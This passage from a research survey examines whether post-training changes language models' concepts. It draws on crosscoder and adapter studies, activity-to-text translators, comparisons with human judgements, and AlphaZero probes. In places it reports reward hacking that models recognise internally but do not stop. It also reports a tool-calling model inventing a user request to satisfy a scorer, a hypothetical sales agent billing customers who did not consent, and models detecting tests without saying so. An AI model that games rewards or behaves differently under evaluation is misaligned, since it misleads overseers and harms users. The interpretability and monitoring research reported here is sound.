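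Adding the resulting vector to the reasoning model's activity made that model backtrack more, but adding it to the base model had no such effect. A vector calculated from the reasoning model itself pointed in much the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical). The base model's vector did not simply make the word "wait" more likely. So the direction existed before the training, and the training gave it a new use.

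However, the direction is only part of the mechanism. It was active across a lot of text, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) used a crosscoder on the same pair of models. Some of the features that most affected the word "wait" were shared by both models, and others were specific to the reasoning model.

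*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that represents only what training changed. Each layer of a language model contains a block, called an MLP, that processes one token at a time. The researchers kept the base model's MLPs and trained a small add-on, the adapter, to supply the difference between those MLPs' output and the output of the reasoning model's MLPs. Each feature in the adapter therefore corresponds to some change in the computation.

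In case studies, researchers compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. A language model sorted the adapter's 229,000 or so features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, responding to things like punctuation or common words. Another 37% responded to mathematics, science or code, and only 9% to anything distinctive of reasoning models. These figures describe where the computation changed, not how many new concepts appeared, because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a feature may reflect an old concept whose output training had only rotated or rescaled.

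Researchers traced the model's habit of hesitating to 5,623 features, about 2.5% of the total. Some promoted words such as "wait", and others responded to the formatting of the prompt. Removing these features from the adapter cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved response length. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a hard mathematics competition.

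In one example, the model had correctly worked out that an answer was 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues found no meaningful influence from the "70" on this prediction. They also found no features that checked the answer or expressed uncertainty in the adapter, the part of the model that training had added. The adapter seemed to trigger "Wait" automatically, without representing the doubt that a reader would take the word to express. This method cannot rule out that the base model's MLPs did some checking.

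Both case studies used distilled models, which learned by imitating a reinforcement-trained model. The studies therefore show the effects of training on reasoning text and give only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Tool use and a single feature

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, studied a version of Qwen2.5-3B that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. They mainly used a crosscoder that reserves some features for each of the two models compared, by fixing the other model's vectors at zero. When they strongly amplified one of the features reserved for the trained model, the share of prompts on which that model called a suitable tool rose by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). With an ordinary crosscoder, a rise of 70 points took 33 features.

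The feature belongs only to the trained model because Shportko and colleagues built the crosscoder that way. It responds to the formatting around tool calls, which is much narrower than a general idea of using tools, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning added a single concept of tool use. The result comes from 40 prompts and the best of many settings, and the researchers had not repeated it on new prompts. They do not claim that the base model lacked the ability altogether.

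The base model provides some evidence that it did not. When the researchers passed its activity through 48 crosscoders, the model went from never naming a suitable tool to naming one 6.8% of the time on average, with no further training, though it never produced the required format. Choosing a tool seems to depend partly on shared features, while the exact layout of a call depends on narrower ones.

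One of their examples also shows that the score is a poor measure of understanding. A prompt listed seven tools but contained no clear request. At first, the model asked what the user wanted. After the researchers amplified the feature, the model invented a user who wanted to split a list of numbers into pairs, then called the correct tool for that task. The scoring program counted this as a success.

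### False differences and missed ones

Crosscoders can make features shared by the original and fine-tuned models look new. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced two such errors to the sparsity penalty.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a small but real vector to zero. Suppose that $\beta$ is 2 and that a feature, when active with strength 1, contributes 3 units to the trained model's activity and 0.8 to the base model's. For a true contribution $s$, the crosscoder learns the vector size $d$ that minimises $(s-d)^2+2d$. This size is $s-1$, or zero if $s-1$ is negative, so it is 2 for the trained model and 0 for the base model. The ratio is then 1, and the feature looks exclusive to the trained model although the base model has it too.

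Latent decoupling happens because the penalty is no lower for one shared feature than for two separate ones. If both models represent a concept with a vector of size 1, the penalty is $1+1=2$ for a shared feature and also 2 for two separate features, one for each model. The crosscoder may therefore list a shared concept twice, as if one model had lost it and the other had gained a replacement.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but a direct test showed that most of them also helped explain the base model's activity. Limiting the number of active features, instead of using a sparsity penalty, largely removed these errors. The remaining chat-only features were mostly easy to interpret, such as one that responded when a user stated something false.

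Shi and colleagues used the kind of penalty that causes these errors, so SFT probably added and removed fewer features than they counted. Their result for reinforcement learning is more reliable, because the errors create false differences and the researchers found few differences.

But other weaknesses of the method could hide real changes. In the Gemma experiment, the activity that the crosscoder failed to rebuild accounted for slightly more of the difference in behaviour over full responses than the activity it did rebuild. New concepts could be in the part it failed to rebuild. Shi and colleagues also did not train their crosscoders on the reinforcement-trained models' own writing. If such a model had developed a concept that it used only in its own reasoning about hard problems, that concept would rarely have been active in the crosscoder's training text.

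Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the trained model uses in new places. Both models share one activation value for each feature, so if an old concept starts to respond to different inputs, the crosscoder may have to represent it as a new one.

### Disuse among shared features

Shi and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as mostly preserving and reweighting features that the base model already had. This is good evidence against large-scale addition or loss of features in their models, but not against disuse, since features would fall into disuse through reweighting.

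Suppose the sales agent has a feature for "the customer agreed", and training on revenue changes the later layers so that this feature no longer affects whether the agent bills. The feature still responds to the same conversations and its vector is as large as before, so a crosscoder would give it a ratio of 0.5, which counts as preserved. Ward and colleagues found that a direction can gain influence over behaviour while staying much the same, and there is no obvious reason why one could not lose influence in the same way.

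Detecting this would require the same intervention in the model before and after the revenue training. Researchers could switch off "the customer agreed" in conversations where the customer did agree, then measure how far the probability of billing falls. If it fell by 40 percentage points before the training and by 2 afterwards, the concept would have fallen into disuse. Shi and colleagues intervened only on features that had become more active. The features that had become less active, at the other end of their ranking, would be a good place to start looking for disuse. Searching there would still miss concepts that remain active but no longer affect the decision.

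*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating rather than by doing the task. If the signal means something like "this is cheating", the models have the concept of cheating, but it does not stop them. This would count as disuse only if the concept had held them back at some earlier stage.

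### Translating internal activity into text

Someone still has to work out what each feature in a crosscoder means. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic instead have a language model describe the internal activity directly. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, describes a snapshot of the model's activity in words. The other, the reconstructor, uses only that description to rebuild the snapshot. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the rebuilt version as accurate as possible.

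The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the researchers tested. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model's activity indicated that it was in a test, although it had not written this anywhere. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

This kind of translation has since become more important to Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the company's interpretability team is shifting from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but is making progress in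 translating activity into text. The company now runs monitors based on such translation tools on its deployed models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

One reason for the change is that models may be doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

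A perfect translation would be strong evidence about the model's concepts, because a description that let the reconstructor rebuild the activity exactly would contain everything in that activity. If people also understood the description as the reconstructor did, English could express all of the activity, though some of it might take a long explanation.

The reconstructor may understand the words differently from how people do. The training rewards two networks for passing a message between them, much like the picture game in which a speaker and listener gave some caption words private meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being readable or faithful. Researchers could check for private meanings by having another model paraphrase each description. If the words have their ordinary meanings, the reconstructor should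 do almost as well with the paraphrase.

In practice the reconstruction is imperfect, and whatever English has no words for is the likeliest part to go missing. The description could read quite normally while this missing part grew. Researchers could track it across saved versions of a model during reinforcement learning by measuring the share of the variation in activity that the descriptions fail to recover:

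$$U=\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert a-\bar a\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat a$ is the rebuilt activity and $\bar a$ is the average. If $U$ rose from 0.2 to 0.4 with descriptions of the same length, twice as large a share would be escaping translation. That could be a sign of addition, provided that the researchers had trained the translator equally well for each version.

Even a perfect translation would not detect disuse, which still takes an intervention to find.

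### Reinforcement learning at frontier scale

The experiments that compared features before and after training used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the clearest result for reinforcement learning comes from short runs. Shi and colleagues trained on each of their 47,000 problems once, in batches of 128, for a total of about 370 batches. They found few changes, but that is weak evidence about the effects of post-training as heavy as that of Cursor's Composer 1.5.

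Larger models may also change more. Shi and colleagues found more features at the extremes in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 4-billion one. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) compared three base models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Most features were shared, but the average ratio leaned furthest towards the trained version in the largest model, which had 14 billion parameters. The features specific to the trained versions included some for self-correction and for checking a calculation, both of which are human concepts.

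The evidence for frontier models is more indirect. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that at least some recognisable concepts, such as being in a test, remain after extensive post-training. But a verbaliser that starts as a language model will tend to produce recognisable ideas whatever input it receives, so the other methods that confirmed the finding are stronger evidence than how natural the descriptions sound.

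Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire. Cammarata reports that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, without first using a tool like a crosscoder to untangle them, and attributes much of the earlier confusion to weak tools and ordinary faults in network design. In InceptionV1, the image network behind Olah's curve, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Improving the network's design, without changing its size or training data, made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret.

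Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, size alone has not yet made networks' concepts alien. But researchers cannot tell from interpretable neurons in a finished model what reinforcement learning changed, or which concepts still drive decisions. To find out, they need to intervene on the same concepts in both the base model and the finished one.

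## Comparisons with human judgements before and after post-training

Psychologists study people's concepts by asking for simple judgements and looking for patterns in the answers. Researchers now give the same tests to language models before and after post-training, and the results seem to conflict. Post-training often makes a model's similarity judgements more like people's, but it also makes the model worse at predicting what people do.

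### Two measurements

The first measurement uses triplets, in which people choose the two most similar of three things. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone pairs the cat with the dog. From thousands of such choices, researchers can estimate how similar people consider different things and compare the results with a model's.

The second measurement uses transcripts of psychology experiments. The model reads a transcript up to a participant's response. Its score is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual response, so a lower score is better.

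Suppose 70% of people give the same wrong answer to a puzzle and the rest get it right. A model that gives those answers probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average score of

$$-0.7\ln 0.7-0.3\ln 0.3\approx 0.61.$$

A model that puts 95% on the right answer and 5% on the common wrong one scores

$$-0.7\ln 0.05-0.3\ln 0.95\approx 2.11.$$

The second model may understand every word of the puzzle as people do, but it predicts people's answers badly because it is good at the puzzle. Conversely, a model could learn which buttons people press in an experiment without sharing the concepts behind their choices.

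### Similarity judgements

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open models on 128 everyday objects, such as a lion and a banjo. Each model answered about 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers turned each model's answers into a map of the objects, then rotated, scaled and shifted it to fit a map based on 4.7 million human choices. They scored each model by the share of the variation in the human map that its map explained.

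Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, predicted a high score better than any other property the researchers examined, including size. It was also a strong predictor on a separate set of 213 emotion words, which matters because most evidence on human-like concepts in base models concerns objects. In the OLMo, Instella and Llama families, where the researchers could compare versions saved between stages of post-training, SFT and preference training raised the score and RLVR had little effect.

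RLVR had little effect, which fits the finding that it leaves most internal features in place. However, the models had to answer a question in a set format, which base models do poorly. Across models, the similarity score correlated at 0.68 with scores on an instruction-following test. Some of the gain from SFT may therefore come from models learning to answer such questions, which they could already do when RLVR began.

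Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, avoided the problem by measuring similarity from the models' internal activity. They gave 32 models single words and checked which of two words lay closer to a third, using the layer that agreed best with people. They also asked the instruction-tuned models the same question in words. The table shows how often some of the models agreed with the majority of human raters. An average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time.

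| Model | Base, internal activity | Instruction-tuned, internal activity | Instruction-tuned, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 66% | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Minitron-4B | 59% | 78% | 67% |
| Gemma2-9B | 77% | 82% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 82% | 82% |

A model's written answers can be misleading. The smallest Qwen model's internal activity matched people almost as well as an average person did, but its answers were worse than a coin toss, even though only 4% of them were invalid. So instruction tuning improves more than the ability to answer questions. The gains were large in only two families, though, and some of the improvement may come from extra context, because tuned models received each word inside a chat template while base models received it alone.

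Some of the models' disagreements with people are not very alien. When asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat", most people chose "meow", while every base model's activity favoured "rat". Based on only a few examples, Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes match words by association where models match them by type.

Their most interesting result for reasoning training comes from two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. At the best layer, the models' internal activity agreed with people on only 64% and 71% of triplets, but the larger model answered 80% correctly after writing out its reasoning. The researchers speculate that a model that can reason at length has less need to store similarity internally in an easily readable form. If so, a test of internal activity could make a concept look lost when the model can still work it out in writing. But both models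 started from versions specialised in mathematics, which may explain the low internal scores just as well.

Studies comparing models with human brain activity have reached different conclusions about the effect of instruction tuning. Linhardt and colleagues cite Aw and colleagues (2024), who found that instruction tuning brought models closer to human brain responses. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Gao and colleagues (2025) found no advantage for instruction-tuned models over base models of the same size.

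### Predicting what people do

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of how well models predict people's responses, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants pressed E for real English words and R for invented ones. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane". A model scores better on that transcript if it gives a higher probability to the mistaken R for "seaplane".

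In the study, base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. Cohen's $d$ measures the gap as the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread. It averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images.

The gap has grown in newer Qwen models:

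| Generation | Gap between base and instruction-tuned models ($d$) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models improved over the same period, so the gap would have grown even if the post-trained models had stayed the same. These figures therefore don't show that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did.

These effects are small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the post-trained model was worse than one from its base model about 53% of the time. But the spread of scores includes differences between easy and hard responses that have nothing to do with training, so an effect can be small by this measure and still be consistent, as this one was.

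The figures also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because a reasoning model has usually been through several kinds of training and the study did not separate them. The difference between 0.11 and 0.14 is too small to be strong evidence.

Greater decisiveness can't fully explain why models match people's answers less well after post-training. A more decisive model would reproduce less of the variety in people's answers, but its most likely answer should match theirs as often as before. Binz and colleagues considered this explanation and found that the most likely answer matched less often. Greater correctness could explain at least part of the change, because a model that stops making a common mistake also stops matching the people who make it. The researchers suggest something similar for reasoning tasks, one of the two areas with the largest gaps. People rely on rules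 of thumb that base models may have picked up, and training for correct answers may override them.

The other area was psycholinguistics. Correctness is a weaker explanation here, because Psych-201 includes free word associations and judgements of how similar two words are, and many of these questions have no right answer. This part of the data is the most likely to show a real change in concepts. A breakdown by task would help, since a model could do worse on free associations just by always giving the most common one.

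Adding details about the participant to the prompt, such as age, education and nationality, did not help, changing $d$ by at most 0.02 in either direction. But Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices from an earlier and smaller collection of experiments, predicted people better than its base model on new tasks, with a $d$ of 0.28. So post-training does not have to make models less human-like, and the effect depends on what the training rewards. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) objects that models like Centaur learn to copy decisions without necessarily capturing the thinking behind them.

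### Human errors, norms and concepts

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) think post-training moves a model's predictions away from what people do and towards what people approve of. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions and counted how often each of the two correlated more strongly with human choices. They left out pairs that gave unusable or very poor predictions.

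| Task | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 81 | 13 |
| Two-choice games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

When people play a game over several rounds, they bluff, retaliate and build reputations, and base models predicted this much better than post-trained models did. In games played once, people stay closer to the textbook solution, and so did the post-trained models. The advantage also switched between rounds of the same game. In bargaining, post-trained models beat base models at prediction by 61 to 32 on the first round, but base models won by 82 to 4 from the second round on. The base models' advantage in repeated games remained when both kinds of model received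 identical prompts.

The lottery result looks inconsistent with Psych-201, where the gap appeared in every area, including risky choices. The difference in scoring may explain some of this. A correlation depends on whether a model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices and, unlike the negative logarithm, doesn't penalise overconfidence.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-trained models still have the relevant knowledge and only express it differently. They argue that if training had simply damaged them, the models would have done worse everywhere. That rules out general damage, but a model could lose its understanding of retaliation while getting better at textbook games. The conclusion also fits poorly with one of their own checks, in which the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do. The base models still beat the post-trained ones in 105 of 108 bargaining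 and negotiation comparisons, so if the post-trained models still have the knowledge, asking for it directly does not bring it out.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect lower scores without any change in concepts. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, consider a model that already answers exactly as people do. Training with a reward $r$ and a KL penalty reweights the model's answers by $e^{\lambda r}$, as in the private-code example, with a larger $\lambda$ for a weaker penalty. The KL divergence from people's answers to the model's is then

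$$D(\lambda)=\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r}\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r],$$

with both averages taken over people's answers. This is zero when $\lambda=0$ and positive otherwise, unless every answer earns the same reward.

For example, suppose 30% of people write thorough replies and 70% write brief ones, and only thorough replies earn a reward of 1. At $\lambda=1$, the share of thorough replies rises to 54% and the divergence is 0.12. At $\lambda=-1$, which penalises thoroughness, the share falls to 14% and the divergence is 0.09. The model becomes less human-like in both cases, although its concept of thoroughness is as good as before.

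The same arithmetic applies if the 30% are people who got a sum right and the model is rewarded for correct answers. So if a model starts out making mistakes as often as people do, successful RLVR has to make it less human-like by this measure.

A model that starts out unlike people could move closer to them, but only if the reward happened to correct the specific ways it differs from them. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent sign of this in three sets of human preferences. They also trained Qwen and Llama models on answers written by people, giving some answers more weight than others. The stronger the weighting, the less probability the models gave to new human answers, whether the weights favoured popular or unpopular answers. Randomly shuffled weights lowered that probability at least as much. Training directly on human answers did the most to make models human-like again.

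A lower prediction score is weak evidence of concept drift, because any training that makes models more correct or more agreeable than people would also lower the score somewhat.

### Image models

Networks that recognise objects in photographs are a useful comparison because they can become less human-like without any reinforcement learning. Most of the networks in these studies learned from human labels. A label, like an outcome reward, specifies the right answer but not how the network should reach it.

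*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared many image networks with people on the task of picking the odd one out of three images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, barely correlated with agreement with people (0.099). Larger networks did no better than small ones, but the training data and objective made a large difference. Networks trained on images with captions, or on very large and varied collections, came closest to people.

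The researchers then used some of the human choices to fit a linear adjustment to each network's activity, and tested it on objects not used in the fitting. Agreement with people improved substantially, reaching 60% to 61.5% in the best networks. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 67%. So the networks represented many human distinctions but weighted them differently from people. Some distinctions, such as those involving sport or royalty, were harder to recover.

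*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) shows that fitting networks to human judgements of triplets pulls very different networks towards the same arrangement. A close match after fitting therefore reveals less about what a network was like before.

On other measures, agreement with human judgements fell as accuracy rose. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) tested how well networks predict which images look alike to people. Beyond a modest level of accuracy, more accurate classifiers predicted this less well, with a correlation of −0.84. The drop was small, from 69.1 for the best network to 67.2 for the worst of the modern ones.

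*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports a clearer reversal. For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the activity of neurons in the monkey visual system better. On one benchmark, this held up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and beyond that point more accurate networks made worse predictions. A highly accurate network from 2023 predicted neural activity only as well as a small one from 2019.

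Researchers asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. The network that matched people best had middling accuracy. More accurate networks relied increasingly on things that people ignore, such as backgrounds and watermarks. They still sorted photographs into human categories, so their answers did not reveal this change.

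The networks in these comparisons differ in design and data as well as in accuracy, so accuracy may not have caused the decline. Attempts to reverse the decline suggest that a network can be accurate and still match people and neurons well. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of images that people had marked when recognising objects, and the networks then matched both people and monkey neurons better. An earlier paper, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), reports that this training removed the trade-off between accuracy and predicting neural responses.

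Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, adjusted one network to match human triplet choices, used it to label a huge number of new triplets, and trained other networks on those labels, a method called AligNet. The biggest gains were on broad distinctions. Before this training, one network placed lizards near plants and fruit, apparently because of their colour, texture or background. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. On triplets from very different categories, agreement with people rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. The networks also learned new categories from a single example more accurately in 32 of 40 tests, and performed better on unusual photographs.

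Language training does not seem to solve the problem by itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and images, roughly matched or slightly beat the better ordinary image networks on these triplets, but did clearly worse than the AligNet ones. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six image models and found that those closer to people on broad similarity were also easier for people to interpret, but that better task performance did not make models easier to interpret.

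The image results weaken the idea that language models' concepts must become less like ours as the models become more capable. They also suggest that developers can't assume a model will keep human-like concepts when it is trained only on whether its answers are correct.

### Detecting the four kinds of drift

Prediction scores are sensitive to rewording. Yuan and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to whole written replies, so a model that expressed the same thoughts in a different style would appear less human-like. Triplet judgements derived from a model's internal activity largely avoid this problem.

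Neither measurement is good at detecting new concepts that a model has added to the human ones. The test items are all things that people have words for, so a new concept would show up only if it changed how the model grouped those items. In the study by Studdiford and colleagues, the score is the share of the human map that the model accounts for, so a model could get a full score while also having concepts that people lack.

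Triplets could detect loss if they covered the right concepts. For the sales agent, researchers could use "agreed", "did not object" and "refused". People would presumably say that someone can fail to object without agreeing. If the agent's activity for the first two became nearly the same during training on revenue, that would be a warning of loss, though a fresh probe might still find the difference. The published tests cover objects, general vocabulary and emotions, and none measures consent or honesty across the stages of post-training.

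Triplet judgements, like crosscoders, can't show whether a model has stopped using a concept it still has. Tests in which the model predicts people's decisions come closer to measuring how it decides, but they don't measure its own decisions. The sales agent, for example, could correctly predict that a human clerk would not send the bill and still send it itself.

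## Self-play and concepts learned without human examples

Most of the networks in these comparisons learned from human text or human labels, which may be why their concepts resemble ours. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is the cleanest test of that explanation. It learned chess from the rules alone, with no human games, through self-play, in which a system generates its own opponents, games or problems. It became stronger than any person. Researchers can use it to study which human concepts a system learns without human examples and what other concepts it learns, but not whether concepts drift away from human ones, because AlphaZero had no human concepts to begin with.

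AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. Given a position, the network assigns each possible move a probability and predicts the result of the game. The search uses the network to explore lines of play and choose a move. During training, AlphaZero played against itself, and the network learned to predict the search's move choices and the results of the games. The improved network then guided the search in the next games. People designed the network and chose how to represent the board, but nothing in the training rewarded human-like play.

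### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They expressed each concept as a formula that gives a number for any position. The formula for having both bishops, for example, gives 1 or 0, while the one for mobility compares how freely each side's pieces can move. Many of the formulas came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose rules for judging positions people wrote by hand. The researchers wrote another 116.

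For each concept, they fitted probes to every layer of the network at many stages of training. Each probe predicted the concept's value from a weighted sum of the network's activity, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-\hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar c)^2},$$

where $c_m$ is the concept's true value in test position $m$, $\hat c_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so their later success reflects something AlphaZero learned.

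| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall judgement of the position | $r^2$ above 0.75 by the tenth layer, from 64,000 training steps on |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Readable, with accuracy rising through the layers |
| Threats, as Stockfish scores them | Most readable in an early layer, much less so in later ones |
| Material, meaning the value of each side's pieces with some adjustment for position | Readable, but less so in later layers after about 100,000 steps |
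| Imbalance, an adjustment for particular combinations of pieces | Readable in early layers but not in the last one |
| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop's | Barely readable anywhere |

Training lasted a million steps, and many concepts became readable at around step 32,000. To see how these concepts related to AlphaZero's judgement, the researchers used six Stockfish concepts to predict the network's forecast of the result. Material gained weight first, while king safety, threats and mobility became important mostly after step 32,000. When they used only the number of each type of piece, by about step 128,000 the weights had approached the values that beginners learn from books.

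Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the researchers, compared games between different versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He thought the version trained for 16,000 steps estimated piece values only crudely, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. So a human expert could describe much of AlphaZero's early progress in ordinary chess terms.

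Some of the overlap was inevitable, because check and checkmate are part of the rules and any good player has to detect them. The piece values are better evidence for natural abstraction, because no rule sets a queen's value at about nine pawns. People and AlphaZero both learned this from which exchanges tend to win games. But chess favours agreement, since people and AlphaZero have the same board, pieces and goal. Consent and honesty depend on relationships between people, and nothing in AlphaZero's training resembles those.

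Even in chess, a few concepts changed in ways that resemble drift. McGrath and colleagues (2022) report in the journal version of their study that imbalance briefly gained a tiny weight in predicting AlphaZero's judgement, then returned to almost none, although early layers still represented it. This looks like disuse, but the researchers measured only correlations and did not intervene on the concept.

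As AlphaZero improved, its concept of a threat became more like Stockfish's and then less like it, which matches the later part of Olah's curve. But one concept is very little evidence, and Stockfish's formula is only an attempt to define what players mean by a threat. AlphaZero could have moved away from the formula and closer to what a grandmaster would say on reflection.

The falling scores in later layers are also ambiguous. The network may use a concept in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fall in a different network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this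 fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The paper calls the deeper representations alien, but the same two explanations could apply here, so the fall alone doesn't show that the network lacks or ignores the human concepts.

AlphaZero's later layers may well contain concepts that people lack. McGrath and colleagues broke the network's activity into recurring patterns without human labels, and could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. They also ran their probes only on positions from human games, so they could easily have missed a concept that matters mainly in the kinds of positions AlphaZero reaches in self-play.

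Retraining AlphaZero from a different random start produced similar human concepts at similar points in training, but different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known chess opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of at least 86%, and the other two gave the other reply a similar probability. So systems can learn similar concepts and still develop different preferences when the reward favours neither option.

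### Searching for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that probes for human concepts can't find. They later published a revised version in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be passed on to help with a task, and assume the network represents each concept as a direction in its activity.

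They start from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves, since what the stronger version learned last is more likely to be new to people. AlphaZero's search produces a chosen line of play and several rejected ones from each position. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more active along the chosen line. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activity $t$ moves into the chosen line and $z_{t,j}^-$ its activity at the same depth in a line that branches off after $j$ moves. The method finds

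$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_{t,j}^-\quad\text{for all } t \text{ and } j.$$

Here $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. A vector of all zeros would satisfy every condition as written, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some margin. Suppose the margin is 1, and one neuron is always 2 units more active in the chosen line, while another is sometimes 1 unit more active and sometimes 1 unit less. The smallest solution gives the first neuron a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of zero. If the choice was meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

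A vector found this way may describe just one position, so the researchers look for other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. These positions become the concept's examples, or prototypes.

Each concept then has to pass two filters, the first of which is teachability. The researchers take an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agrees with the final one on a concept's examples, and train it to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of them. If the concept is useful, this student should improve on examples it has not seen. As a control, they train the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student improved much more with the concept's examples, and 50 passes through a small set of them had the same effect as between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play.

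The novelty filter compares how well the network's activity in AlphaZero's games and in human games can account for the concept. If $H_k$ and $A_k$ are the spaces spanned by $k$ basic directions from human and AlphaZero games, the score is

$$\min_{h\in H_k}\lVert v-h\rVert^2-\min_{a\in A_k}\lVert v-a\rVert^2.$$

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts with a positive score for every $k$ they tried.

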